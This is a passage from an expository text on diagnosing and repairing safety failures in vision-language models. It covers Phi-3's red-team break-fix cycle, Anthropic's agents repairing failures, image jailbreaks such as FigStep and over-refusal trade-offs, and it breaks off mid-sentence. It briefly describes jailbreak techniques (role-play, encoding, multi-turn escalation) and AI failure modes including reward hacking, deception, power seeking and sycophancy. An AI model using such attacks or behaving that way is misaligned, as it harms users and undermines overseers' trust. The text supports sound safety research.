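Intervening in the first one to three steps was usually enough. Averaged over five models, the attack success rate fell from 44.0% to 5.3%, while accuracy on visual mathematics problems stayed at about 63.5%. Checking each step was worth the extra effort, because a fixed safety phrase at the start of every answer reduced attack success only to 31.8% and lowered accuracy to 60.9%.

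The inserted phrase mattered as well. When the researchers sampled up to 20 alternative steps without it and kept the safest, the score stayed below the threshold, whereas two samples could be enough to reach it with the phrase. This supports the claim that a safe path exists but the model is unlikely to take it, although the phrase also serves as an instruction.

SafeThink added between 0.1 and 0.6 seconds to responses that took about seven to nine seconds. Ghosal and colleagues measured this on attack prompts, and long answers to harmless questions would need more checks. They chose the phrase using samples from the four benchmarks they tested on. Mathematics problems rarely resemble harmful requests, so stable accuracy on them is weak evidence that SafeThink avoids over-refusal. The method needs no training, but it does need access to the reasoning as the model writes it.

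### Choosing a remedy

A fix outside the weights is a good first response when a failure is severe and a guard or instruction can catch it reliably. It limits the harm while engineers look for the cause. But the team may then wrongly treat the problem as solved. Pixtral-12B was as vulnerable behind a text-only guard as with no guard, and anyone who downloads an open model can run it without its guard.

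Blocking is also the wrong response to some failures. The runner at the cliff edge needs a warning, and a refusal would be only slightly more useful than the original advice. A car that rejects an unsafe plan still needs a safe one. In these cases, developers have to use an instruction, steering or training to get a better answer from the model.

For the driver-warning model, the easiest remedy to try is an instruction to list the people and vehicles in the scene before giving advice. This is also the last test proposed for diagnosing the model.

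In the table below, "experiment" means that someone tested the remedy on a failure of roughly this kind, and "reasoning" means that the remedy was only inferred from the diagnosis. Most of the experiments did not first confirm the cause of each failure, so they are stronger evidence that the remedy works than that it suits the diagnosed cause.

| Diagnosed cause | Remedy | Basis | Evidence | Usual side effect |
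|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information not seen by the guard | A guard that reads images | Experiment | Zhang and colleagues: 99 of 100 harmful pictures blocked, against none | More harmless requests blocked |
| Information not seen by the model | A better image encoder | Reasoning | Theodoridis and colleagues suggest it but did not test it | The rest of the model may need retraining |
| Seen but not used: harmful request | Steering with a probe, or a safety phrase during reasoning | Experiment | Wang and colleagues; Ghosal and colleagues | False alarms and some delay |
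| Seen but not used: missed hazard | An instruction to list what is in the scene first | Reasoning | None yet for this use | Longer answers |
| Learned shortcut | Unlearning | Experiment | Chen and colleagues: attack success after rewording of 10.2%, against 55.0% with fine-tuning | Irrelevant replies |
| Learned shortcut | Matched safe and unsafe examples | Mostly reasoning | Wu and colleagues did not isolate the effect of the pairs | Over-refusal if harmless matches are missing |
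| Missing examples in the model's training | Targeted generated data | Experiment, accuracy only | Xu, Zhang and colleagues: a gain for yellow hair but not for red | Loss of other skills if training uses only the new data |
| Missing examples in the guard's training | Generated variants of observed attacks | Experiment, text only | Peng and colleagues: attack success of 1.3%, against 12% without variants | Slightly more refusals |
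| Unclear policy | A more specific instruction, tested in several positions | Experiment on unanswerable questions; reasoning for harmful requests | Suresh and colleagues | Refusal of questions the model could answer |
| Clear policy that the model ignores | Steering with a gate | Experiment on topic limits; reasoning for harmful requests | Yang and colleagues | Refusal of nearly everything if the gate fails |

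## Testing a repair and repeating the cycle

A repaired model usually does better on the cases engineers used to repair it. The acceptance test has to show whether the improvement extends to other cases of the same failure mode and whether the repair has damaged anything else. The table lists five kinds of test, with examples for the driver-warning model, which usually recognised half-hidden pedestrians at night but gave no warning.

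| Test | Example | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| New cases of the same mode, made by a different method | Real photographs, if an image generator made the training scenes | The model has learned the look of generated scenes |
| Reworded and visually altered cases | "Anything I should know?" instead of "Any dangers ahead?"; the same street in rain | The model reacts to a phrase or a layout |
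| Harmless look-alikes | A parked van at night with nobody behind it; a question about a road sign | The model warns or refuses too often |
| General ability | Counting cars, reading signs, everyday photographs | The model has lost other skills |
| Previously repaired modes | Cyclists in fog, if an earlier repair dealt with them | An old fault has returned |

A regression is a case that the model handled correctly before the repair and fails after it. To find regressions, engineers need to run the old and new models on the same cases and compare the results case by case, because a repair that corrects ten cases and breaks ten others leaves the total number of failures unchanged.

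### Keeping the test separate from the repair

The tool that found the failures can easily produce more test cases, but they will miss the same kinds of failure that its first cases missed. Suppose a program found the night failures by placing pedestrians behind vans in a driving simulator, and engineers then used it to make both the training and test scenes. The model could pass by learning to warn about that simulator's vans. The test would not show whether the model still misses pedestrians behind hedges, because the program never draws hedges.

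Reusing the judge that approved the training answers causes a similar problem, because the repaired model may have learned the judge's mistakes. For example, if the judge wrongly accepts "drive carefully tonight" as a warning about a pedestrian, training teaches the model this phrase. The judge accepts it again in the test, and the measured failure rate falls even though the model still does not warn drivers about the pedestrian. Using the same judge for the old and new models does not fix this, because only the new model has trained on the judge's mistakes. A different judge should score both models, and people should check a sample of its decisions.

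Testing many repairs on the same cases also weakens the test. If a useless repair has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of 20 such repairs passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Engineers therefore need a second set of cases that they use only once, on the final candidate.

### The driver-warning model after its repair

Suppose the engineers fine-tune the driver-warning model on night scenes whose reference answers mention the pedestrian. On 240 new cases, the original model again omits 66 warnings (27.5%, with an interval of 22.2% to 33.5%), while the repaired model omits 14 (5.8%, with an interval of 3.5% to 9.6%). The intervals don't overlap, so chance cannot plausibly explain the improvement.

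The engineers also give both models 500 harmless requests, such as a question about a road sign in a night photograph. The original model refuses 15 (3.0%, interval 1.8–4.9%) and the repaired model refuses 45 (9.0%, interval 6.8–11.8%). At least 30 of the repaired model's refusals are regressions, and all 45 would be if it now answers the 15 requests that the original refused.

Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on how often each situation occurs. If the slice makes up one driving scene in 1,000, as before, and drivers make one harmless request per scene, the repair restores about 0.22 warnings and adds 60 refusals over 1,000 scenes. That is about 280 more refusals for each restored warning. A missed pedestrian is far worse than an unanswered question, but a driver who gets three times as many refusals may switch the system off and get no warnings at all.

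The refusals may also mean that the model has learned to use darkness as a shortcut for deciding when to refuse. If the engineers had decided before the test to cap the increase in refusals at two percentage points, this repair would fail, no matter how good the result on pedestrians was.

The engineers start the next round by grouping the new refusals as they would any other errors. If most involve night photographs, the training data likely has too few harmless requests about such photographs. The engineers can add some, retrain the model and repeat all the tests on new cases.

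### What a clean result can prove

Even a test with no failures leaves room for some. If a model's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Ding and colleagues' repaired model gave no harmful answers on 100 cases with real photographs, but its true rate of harmful answers on such cases could still be as high as about 3%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 tests without a failure, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. The tests must also be independent, so 100 nearly identical images of one street would be much weaker evidence.

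Small regressions are just as hard to rule out. One common rule is to accept a repair if the confidence intervals from before and after it overlap. In the invented example, refusals could rise from 15 to 33 out of 500 and the repair would still pass. Comparing the results for each request before and after the repair is much more sensitive. If the model still refuses the original 15 requests and now refuses 18 others, all 18 changes are in the same direction. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of this would be about one in 260,000.

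Losses too small to fail the test can add up over several rounds, so developers should compare each new version with the original model as well as the previous version.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft used repeated rounds of repair on Phi-3, a family of small text-only models that it released in 2024. Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues (2024), in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training*, call this a "break-fix" cycle and describe five stages:

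1. Collect public safety examples and write new ones for the risks that the red team has reported.
2. Train the model on these examples, mixed with ordinary ones, by supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation.
3. Run safety and quality benchmarks to choose which versions to test further.
4. Give those versions to a red team that works independently of the training team.
5. Use the results to identify weaknesses for the next round.

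The red team imitated users who asked directly for harmful content and users who tried known tricks, such as encoding the request or escalating over several messages. Software ran many of the attacks, and people checked its scoring.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average. The test used prompts from the red team whose findings had guided the training data, so the result is good evidence that the known weaknesses shrank but weaker evidence that others did. The test was still partly independent of the training data, because the red team's categories of harm did not always match those in the data.

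On XSTest, the finished Phi-3-small refused 96.5% of harmful prompts and 26.4% of harmless ones, while the finished Phi-3-medium refused 79.0% of harmful prompts and 12.4% of harmless ones. Because these figures cover only the finished models, they do not show how much the cycle increased over-refusal. One weakness remained in a later model, Phi-3.5-MoE. The model usually refused direct requests, but the red team could still obtain sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech through role-play over several messages, in all four languages the team tested.

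### Fixes in the multimodal Phi models

Microsoft took nearly the same approach to text safety in Phi-4-Multimodal, which accepts text, images and speech. The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes one failure that Microsoft named, fixed and retested, in speech rather than images. The model sometimes guessed sensitive facts about users from their voices, such as their religion or medical conditions. It did so on 27% of several hundred test prompts that asked it to guess, and on 0.4% after Microsoft added a system prompt. A full acceptance test would also check harmless voice requests, such as one from a user who states their profession and asks for advice about it.

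The report's image results compare Phi-4-Multimodal with its predecessor, Phi-3.5-Vision, so they do not isolate the effect of a repair. On a scale from 0 to 10, where higher is safer, the score rose from 5.44 to 6.39 on the public benchmark RTVLM, but fell from 9.10 to 8.91 on VLGuard and from 8.16 to 7.96 on an internal test. Phi-4-Multimodal also refused 26.4% of XSTest's harmless text prompts, compared with 21.2% for the text-only Phi-3.5-mini.

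The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) gives defect rates of 1.4% on a text safety test and 4.5% on an image safety test. It gives no figures from before the safety training, so the effect of that training is unknown. The training data included VLGuard, which Microsoft had used to test the earlier Phi-4-Multimodal. A good VLGuard score for the newer model would therefore be weak evidence of safety on other requests.

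### Anthropic's automated repairs

AI agents can now run much of the cycle themselves. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) report that their agent reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak in language models. In a larger Anthropic study that followed in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents repair ten kinds of failure, using only text tests.

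For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, and the agents used the scores to plan their next attempts. They could not train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the repair achieved:

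gap closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

The overall score was the geometric mean across the benchmarks, which penalises uneven repairs. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 1% of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 20%, although the ordinary average is 60%. The table gives the overall score of the best method for each failure.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
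| Reward hacking | Exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96 |
| Deception | Stating something it knows to be false when under pressure | 82 |
| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction hidden in the data it processes | 79 |
| Jailbreaks | Answering a harmful request disguised by an attack | 67 |
| Social bias | Letting a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60 |
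| Privacy violation | Revealing or using personal information where it should not | 57 |
| Power seeking | Taking covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41 |
| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40 |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently when it does not know | 39 |
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief instead of the truth | 26 |

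The agents tuned their methods to these benchmarks, so the independent tests matter more. On a benchmark the agents never saw, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The repairs also helped in nearly all tests with Petri, a tool in which one AI model holds conversations designed to provoke a failure and another scores the worst behaviour from 1 to 10.

Higher benchmark scores did not always mean safer behaviour in Petri. On deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5, a mid-ranked repair 5.4 and the top-ranked repair 5.7. On prompt injection, the corresponding scores were 8.7, 2.5 and 2.1. The mid-ranked repairs therefore achieved most of the improvement, although Chen, Wen and Kirchner checked only four methods for each failure.

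They also tested what happens when agents tune a repair to a single benchmark. Three teams each worked on a different jailbreak benchmark, and the median agent's best method closed 69.3%, 24.2% and 79.2% of the gap on the respective benchmarks. On three other benchmarks, each team's winning method changed the average score by no more than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. A team that retested only on its own benchmark would have mistaken its method for a successful repair.

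A similar test on prompt injection gave a less clear result. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on its own benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it widened the gap by 11.9% on a third. Chen, Wen and Kirchner conclude that the repair was specific to the benchmark, but their chart shows it closing 69.4% of the gap on a fourth, which involves tools. Some narrow repairs evidently carry over to other benchmarks, but researchers cannot tell which from the score on the original benchmark.

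#### Checks for side effects

The agents' methods also had to pass tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following. The evaluator rejected a method only if the confidence interval for its score on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a method could pass even if it lowered a score by up to about 11 to 13 points.

Instruction-following got worse in all ten winning repairs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. None of the drops was large enough to trigger a rejection, but a decline in all ten is hard to attribute to chance. The paper's abstract says the methods preserve general capability, while its appendix says more accurately that the check "rules out a collapse".

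In two longer runs on larger models, the agents worked on ten safety problems at once, and a method also failed if it increased over-refusal. Over-refusal was the main obstacle, and contributed to 69 of 73 rejections in the run on GLM-4-32B. The highest-scoring rejected method scored 48.0 overall, compared with 21.6 for the best accepted one, so the agents could achieve much of the apparent safety gain only by making the model refuse more. The over-refusal check was limited because it used the same adversarial conversations as the safety problems, not a separate set of harmless requests.

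#### The comparison with human researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten failures, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents learned from every attempt, but the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result also looks better than it is because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest score is partly luck. Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison.

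In Anthropic's summary of the study, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. That difference looks especially large, but the agents' figure averages the best methods from several runs, while the human figure averages all six ideas. According to the same summary, the agents' best method was only 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

#### A repair on a frontier model

In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of its alignment training. After more than 50 attempts in about 60 hours, the best dataset, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap. The released Opus 4.8 had closed 72%. Both figures come from the Petri audit, the same test on which Sonnet 5 had been trying to improve the model's results, so a different test might show a wider difference between the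 two models.

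## Does fixing one failure mode fix others?

Repairing one failure mode might also fix related ones, so a team with ten failure reports may not need ten repairs. But the repair might also make other failure modes worse. In tests, the effects on untargeted modes range from large improvements to large losses, though most of these tests use older models and several measure accuracy instead of refusals.

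### The transfer table

Transfer is the effect of repairing one failure mode on the failure rate of another. To measure it, engineers start from the original model, repair mode i alone, and test the result on every mode j:

T(i, j) = failure rate on j after repairing i − failure rate on j before

A negative number means fewer failures. The diagonal cells, where i = j, give the direct effect of each repair. The other cells show whether a repair reduced, increased or did not change failures in a mode it did not target.

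Suppose engineers do this for three faults of the driver-warning model, using 240 test cases for each kind of missed hazard and 500 harmless requests. The first row shows failure rates in per cent, and the other rows show changes in percentage points.

| | No warning: half-hidden pedestrian at night | No warning: cyclist in fog | Harmless request refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any repair | 27.5 | 20.0 | 3.0 |
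| Pedestrian repair | −21.7 | −7.5 | +6.0 |
| Cyclist repair | −0.8 | −15.8 | +0.4 |
| Refusal repair | +10.0 | +0.4 | −2.0 |

The pedestrian repair also helps with cyclists, but the cyclist repair barely helps with pedestrians, so transfer can be one-way. The refusal repair, which trains the model on harmless requests, makes it miss more pedestrians.

Averages hide many of a repair's effects on individual failure modes. The pedestrian repair lowers the three failure rates by an average of 7.7 points, which looks like a clear success even though refusals have tripled. The average change in the two untargeted modes is −0.8 points, which looks like no transfer, although both modes changed considerably.

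A cell near zero is also weak evidence of no effect. If the 240 cases before and after the repair were separate samples, the true change behind the −0.8 could be anywhere from about 9 points better to 7 points worse. Comparing results case by case on the same set narrows this range. A large table will also show some transfer by chance, since ten failure modes give 90 cells off the diagonal. Engineers can guard against this by repeating each repair with different random seeds and retraining a copy of the model on ordinary data as a control.

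The evidence bears on four questions:

1. Does a repair carry over to new cases of the same mode?
2. Does it carry over from text to images, or from images to text?
3. Does it help with other modes that have the same cause?
4. What does it do to modes with a different cause?

### New cases of the same mode

If a repair fails on new cases of the failure mode it targets, its results on other modes mean little. Repairs usually carry over to new cases made in the same way as the original ones, but less reliably to the same request in another form. For example, rewording requests restored many harmful answers in the fine-tuned models that Chen, Yao and colleagues tested.

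A change of visual style can have a similar effect. In *One Modality to Forget Them All*, Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026) applied unlearning to three VLMs from 2023, using only written requests. The repair also seemed to work on FigStep, a set of harmful requests typeset as images, where the models' rate of failing to refuse was below 5%. That rate was 58–69% on 90 new images of typeset requests that Balaji and colleagues made in 11 styles, including role-play and disguised wording.

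Some of those replies were harmless because they were garbled. Llama Guard 4, the automatic judge, rated 16–39% of the replies harmful. This is probably too low, because in a sample that people labelled, it missed 49% of the harmful answers overall and 74% of those that models gave after unlearning. The results for the new images include no failure rate from before unlearning, so they cannot go in the transfer table, but they show that many failures remained after a repair that looked almost complete on FigStep.

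### Between text and images

A repair made with text alone would be cheap, because harmful written examples are much easier to collect than harmful pictures. Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, reasoned that it might be enough, since the language model writes every answer whatever form the request takes. They trained adapters in the language models of LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.6-7B and left the image encoder and connecting layer alone. The training loss was

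loss = −0.5 × loss on a harmful answer + loss on a refusal + change on ordinary questions

The minus sign makes the harmful answer less likely. The second term trains the model to give a stock refusal instead, and the third penalises departures from the original model's answers to ordinary questions. Unlike the unlearning that Chen, Yao and colleagues used, this version trains on refusals, so it could teach the same kind of shortcut.

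Chakraborty and colleagues compared text-only unlearning with training on two sets of image attacks, FigStep and JailBreakV, which combines attacks from eight sources. They tested on a separate part of JailBreakV and on Jailbreak in Pieces, which pairs harmless-looking text with specially altered images. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's responses that Llama Guard judged harmful.

| Training | Written requests | Jailbreak in Pieces | JailBreakV |
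|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 75.7 | 37.5 |
| Unlearning on text | 6.0 | 7.5 | 1.8 |
| Unlearning on FigStep | 11.1 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| Fine-tuning on FigStep | 15.1 | 61.1 | 38.2 |
| Fine-tuning on JailBreakV | 9.8 | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Text-only unlearning reduced harmful answers to both kinds of image attack far more than harmful answers to written requests, which were less common to begin with. In LLaVA-1.6, the rates of harmful answers fell from 54.9% to 2.1% on Jailbreak in Pieces and from 40.7% to 1.6% on JailBreakV. Accuracy on everyday photographs hardly changed. However, a model trained to predict human preferences gave LLaVA-1.5's answers to ordinary written questions a lower average score (0.31, down from 0.49). No measure of usefulness counted refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

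The paper concludes that unlearning with images offers no added benefit, but its comparison is too narrow to show this. The text examples covered many kinds of harm, while the only images used for unlearning were typeset requests. On Jailbreak in Pieces, ordinary fine-tuning on the more varied image attacks did about as well as text-only unlearning. Chakraborty and colleagues themselves suggest that the range of harms in the data matters more than whether the data includes images.

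Other text-only repairs have had mixed results. The text-only safety set that Zong and colleagues tried left typeset attacks almost as successful as before. Ding and colleagues nearly eliminated successful typeset attacks with a text-only repair, but made almost no progress on scenes like the cliff edge. A text repair can plausibly help when the image contains a request the model has learned to refuse in text prompts, but it gives the model no practice in working out what a harmless-looking scene implies.

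Balaji and colleagues tested whether unlearning on text protects against image attacks, and vice versa. After three models underwent unlearning on text, Llama Guard judged fewer than 0.5% of each model's answers to FigStep harmful. The researchers also applied unlearning to image attacks and tested the models on 72 written requests. Harmful answers fell from 26 to 10 in LLaVA-1.5, from 23 to 7 in IDEFICS and from 11 to 2 in InstructBLIP. Image repairs therefore helped with text, though many failures remained in LLaVA-1.5 and IDEFICS.

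Balaji and colleagues conclude that transfer is weaker from images to text than from text to images, but they also used different training data and different tests for the two directions. Some of the 72 written requests are reasonable questions, such as which materials mining companies use for controlled demolition, so answering them is not necessarily a failure, and a model that refuses them all is over-refusing.

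They attribute the differences between the models to how each connects images to its language model. InstructBLIP, for example, compresses every picture into 32 vectors, which may force the language model to treat images and text more alike. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only one model of each design, and the three models also differ in their image encoders and training histories.

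### Other harms, tasks and attacks

Researchers have rarely confirmed the causes of two failure modes before testing whether fixing one also fixes the other. More often, they have trained models on some harms, tasks or attacks and tested them on others that plausibly share a cause.

Training on FigStep is a small test of whether fixing one attack family fixes others. Fine-tuning on FigStep's images of typeset requests reduced harmful answers on Jailbreak in Pieces by 14.6 points but did not help on JailBreakV, although JailBreakV includes some similar attacks. Chakraborty and colleagues did not report results on new typeset requests, so it is unclear whether the fine-tuning worked on FigStep itself. If it didn't, there was no improvement to transfer. Unlearning on the same images reduced harmful answers on Jailbreak in Pieces by 47.2 points, so the training method can affect how much a repair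 transfers even when the data and the tested failure modes stay the same.

To test transfer between harm categories, Ding and colleagues removed privacy and self-harm from the Multi-Image Safety training data. They tested on those categories in their own test set and on other benchmarks, and report that the safety gains extended to the unseen categories. The other benchmarks strengthen the evidence because their own test set has the same two-picture format as the training data. A general increase in caution could still explain part of the result, since training on the complete dataset raised over-refusal on MOSSBench. Adding 5,000 ordinary examples to VLGuard did not help its safety training extend to other cases.

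The fine-tuning in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* also improved safety on Asimov-2.0, a set of 164 items about situational safety from a domain that the training left out. The evaluation included 600 harmless items to check for over-refusal, but these match the tests of direct harm and social bias, so they are weaker evidence about over-refusal in situations like those in Asimov-2.0.

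Similar training works on robots, at least on average. In *HazardArena* (2026), fine-tuning with refusals cut the unsafe-task completion rate of π0, a VLA that controls a robot, from 33% to 4%, while its success rate on safe tasks stayed at 36%. These figures are averages over tasks, so one hazard could have improved much less than the rest. Hazard categories need separate figures because results can vary between them. When the same study used a VLM to check the robot's actions instead, the VLM caught every electrical, fire and privacy hazard in one setting, but its false alarms were most frequent for fire and personal hazards.

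Fine-tuning in a narrow domain can also cause harmful behaviour outside it. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents (2026)* describes VLMs that were fine-tuned on harmful conversations in a narrow domain and then gave harmful, stereotyped answers to general questions about images. Tests with images revealed more of this behaviour than tests with text alone, so a team that retested only in text would have underestimated the damage. This does not mean that a narrow repair will have equally broad effects.

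### When removing one shortcut exposes another

A repair aimed at one cause of failure sometimes does nothing for failures with a different cause, as when SafeFix left accuracy on rocky backgrounds unchanged. It can also make them worse. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) studied this in image classifiers, and all its results concern accuracy. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, pasted onto a background. The classifier has to decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck. In training, the background and the second object each match the car type 95% of the time, so the classifier can do well by using either as a shortcut.

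Some repair methods use labels that identify the shortcut in each training image. One of these, group DRO, gives more weight to the groups of images on which the model does worst. The table shows how many points of accuracy the classifier loses, relative to images like those in training, when the background, the object or both point to the wrong car type.

| Training | Misleading background | Misleading object | Both misleading |
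|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Repairing the background shortcut more than doubled the accuracy loss from a misleading object, and repairing the object shortcut more than doubled the loss from a misleading background. Here too, the damage is hard to see in the average. With background labels, the mean of the three losses falls from 31.9 to 29.2 points, even though accuracy with a misleading object is much worse.

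Li and colleagues also tested repairs on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They found that classifiers used a watermark as a sign of the class "carton", because many training photographs of cartons carried one. They retrained a classifier's last layer on images with altered watermarks, textures or backgrounds. Their results give a three-by-three table of how each repair affected reliance on each shortcut. A misleading shortcut lowers accuracy, and each number is the change in that loss after the repair, so negative numbers are improvements.

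| Repair | Watermark | Texture | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | −19.62 | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Texture | +0.53 | −5.44 | +0.47 |
| Background | −0.39 | −1.02 | −0.52 |

The harmful effects are much smaller than in UrbanCars, at about half a point or less. The background repair even helped more with texture than with backgrounds. Li and colleagues also measured the watermark shortcut a second way, by how much a watermark raises accuracy on cartons. They report that the texture and background repairs each increased this gain from 30 to 36 points, but the standard ImageNet test has only 50 carton photographs, so the difference is three images. The evidence of serious harm therefore comes mainly from UrbanCars, where the shortcuts are artificial and unusually strong.

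Li and colleagues' remedy addresses all the known shortcuts at once. It trains a separate last layer for each kind of altered image, and another small classifier sets each layer's weight for a new image. On UrbanCars, this cut the three losses to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 points. It works only for shortcuts that engineers already know about and can alter in the training images.

#### Why one repair can expose another fault

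A simple model in Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, explains how this can happen. A classifier adds up the evidence for and against the right answer:

margin = strength of the real features + shortcuts that point to the right answer − shortcuts that point to the wrong answer

It answers correctly when the margin is positive. A fully repaired shortcut drops out of the sum.

Suppose the car itself has a strength of 2, the background 2.5 and the object 3. A car with a matching background and a misleading object has a margin of 2 + 2.5 − 3 = 1.5, so the classifier gets it right. Repairing the background shortcut removes the 2.5 that had offset most of the object's effect. The margin falls to 2 − 3 = −1, and the classifier gets it wrong. Accuracy can therefore fall even if the classifier relies on the object no more than before, although Li and colleagues describe the effect as amplified reliance.

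In the same example, the margin in the worst case, when both shortcuts are misleading, rises from −3.5 to −1. Alavi proves that in this model an added repair never lowers the worst group's margin, even when other groups get worse. A team that tracked only the worst group would therefore miss the new failures.

Alavi tested the prediction on pictures of cats and dogs with four added shortcuts: a corner patch, a colour tint, a border and a faint pattern. He trained networks with all 16 combinations of repairs on the same underlying pictures and tested each on all 16 combinations of misleading shortcuts.

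The networks got almost none of the worst group right without any repair, and 70.9% right with all four shortcuts repaired. When a repair removed a shortcut that had pointed to the right answer while another still pointed to the wrong one, accuracy fell by 32.7 points on average. Among the changes too large to be chance, 97.6% went in the predicted direction. Accuracy was predicted to stay the same in groups whose misleading shortcuts had all been repaired already, but it fell by 8.5 points.

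In a larger version with eight shortcuts, Alavi repaired four and tested on pictures where only the other four were misleading. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points, and none of the 15 groups improved significantly. The losses were smaller on photographs of birds, where the real features were easier to learn. Repairing the background shortcut reduced accuracy on bird photographs with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%.

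### What happens to the rest of the failure landscape

UrbanCars and Alavi's pictures have a few planted shortcuts. Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, looked at many ordinary conditions before and after a repair. Their tests cover accuracy, the quality of summaries and gender bias in generated images, with no harmful requests. The method has three steps:

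1. A search program learns by reinforcement learning which changes to an input make the model fail. For image classifiers, it chooses among 125 combinations of rotation, darkness and colour saturation.
2. The results form a map of failures, and a person picks the ones that matter most in real use.
3. Engineers fine-tune the model on those conditions, and the program searches again.

The repaired failures became less prominent, and others became the main problem. In BART, a model that summarises text, the leading cause of bad summaries changed from deleting a random word in the input to repeating one. In T5, another summariser, it changed from repeating a word to removing punctuation. Fine-tuning the image generator Stable Diffusion on pictures with equal numbers of men and women reduced the ratio of men to women from 1.65 to 1.16. The worst condition changed from an artist in a research centre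 to a scientist in a corporate office.

A new worst condition does not prove that the repair caused harm. Once the largest failure shrinks, another has to be the largest, even if it has not changed. The way Sagar and colleagues draw the map adds to the problem. The program gives each condition a value Q for how well it exposes failures, and the map shows

P(condition) = exp(Q) / sum of exp(Q) over all conditions

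These numbers always add up to 100%. If three conditions have values of 3, 2 and 1, the map shows 67%, 24% and 9%. If a repair lowers the first value to 0 and changes nothing else, the second condition rises from 24% to 67%.

Sagar and colleagues also measured how much the map changed at different distances from the repaired condition. In the classifiers, nearby conditions generally changed more than distant ones, which suggests that a repair for dark images is most likely to affect slightly lighter ones. Their measure shows the size of the change but not whether the model got better or worse. The study is good evidence that engineers should search for failures again after a repair, but it does not provide the failure rates needed for a transfer table.

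### Does a shared cause predict transfer?

If two failure modes have the same cause, removing it should help both. Suppose the driver-warning model recognises both the half-hidden pedestrian and the cyclist in fog but warns about neither. Training it to warn about the hazards it recognises should reduce both failures. If instead the image encoder misses the cyclist because of the fog, the same training should do little to reduce that failure.

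Results from driving tests by Theodoridis and colleagues fit this explanation. Reinforcement learning improved VST's answers about a truck's blinker, which the model already had the information to identify, but not its answers about a pedestrian's direction, for which that information was mostly missing. However, this is only one comparison, and the training did not target either failure.

In *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, fine-tuning moved the internal activations for harmful requests towards each model's refusal direction, both for questions about the image and for requests to locate something in it. The shift was largest for location requests, which the models had refused less often, while activations for harmless requests barely moved. We would expect this pattern if both failures came from a weak link between harmful requests and refusal. However, the finding is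 a correlation, and the same training could have corrected two separate faults.

Other results are harder to explain by a shared cause. AuditDM's examples improved scores on many benchmarks at once, and training data built from LLaVA's errors helped Qwen2.5-VL more than it helped LLaVA. Good training data can apparently help with unrelated faults. In safety tests, a model that has learned to refuse more will also improve on every kind of harmful request, whatever caused its earlier failures.

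Two of the studies varied what they repaired but kept the underlying data the same. Balaji and colleagues used the same image attacks to train the image encoder, the connecting layer or the language model. Only training that included the language model made responses to written requests safer. Training the image encoder alone could not have done this, because written requests never pass through it. The result confirms that a repair transfers only between failures that share a component, but two failures can involve the same language model and still have different causes.

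Balaji and colleagues also restricted unlearning to the parts of the language model that most affected both kinds of input. With the same training data, harmful answers to written requests fell from 10 to 1 out of 72 in LLaVA-1.5 and to zero in the other two models. This is better evidence that the choice of parts matters, although the restricted version also changed fewer parts. However, the scores come from Llama Guard, which missed most of the harmful answers given after unlearning. LLaVA-1.5's non-refusal rate also rose slightly, from 40.3% to 43.1%.

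Alavi's experiment comes closer to varying the cause, because it repaired every combination of four shortcuts using the same pictures. It shows that repairing one cause does not necessarily help with another. But each shortcut was a separate cause, so the experiment could not test whether failures that look different but share a cause improve together.

None of these studies gave the same two failure modes a shared cause in one model and separate causes in another, then applied the same repair to both. An experiment of this kind could work as follows:

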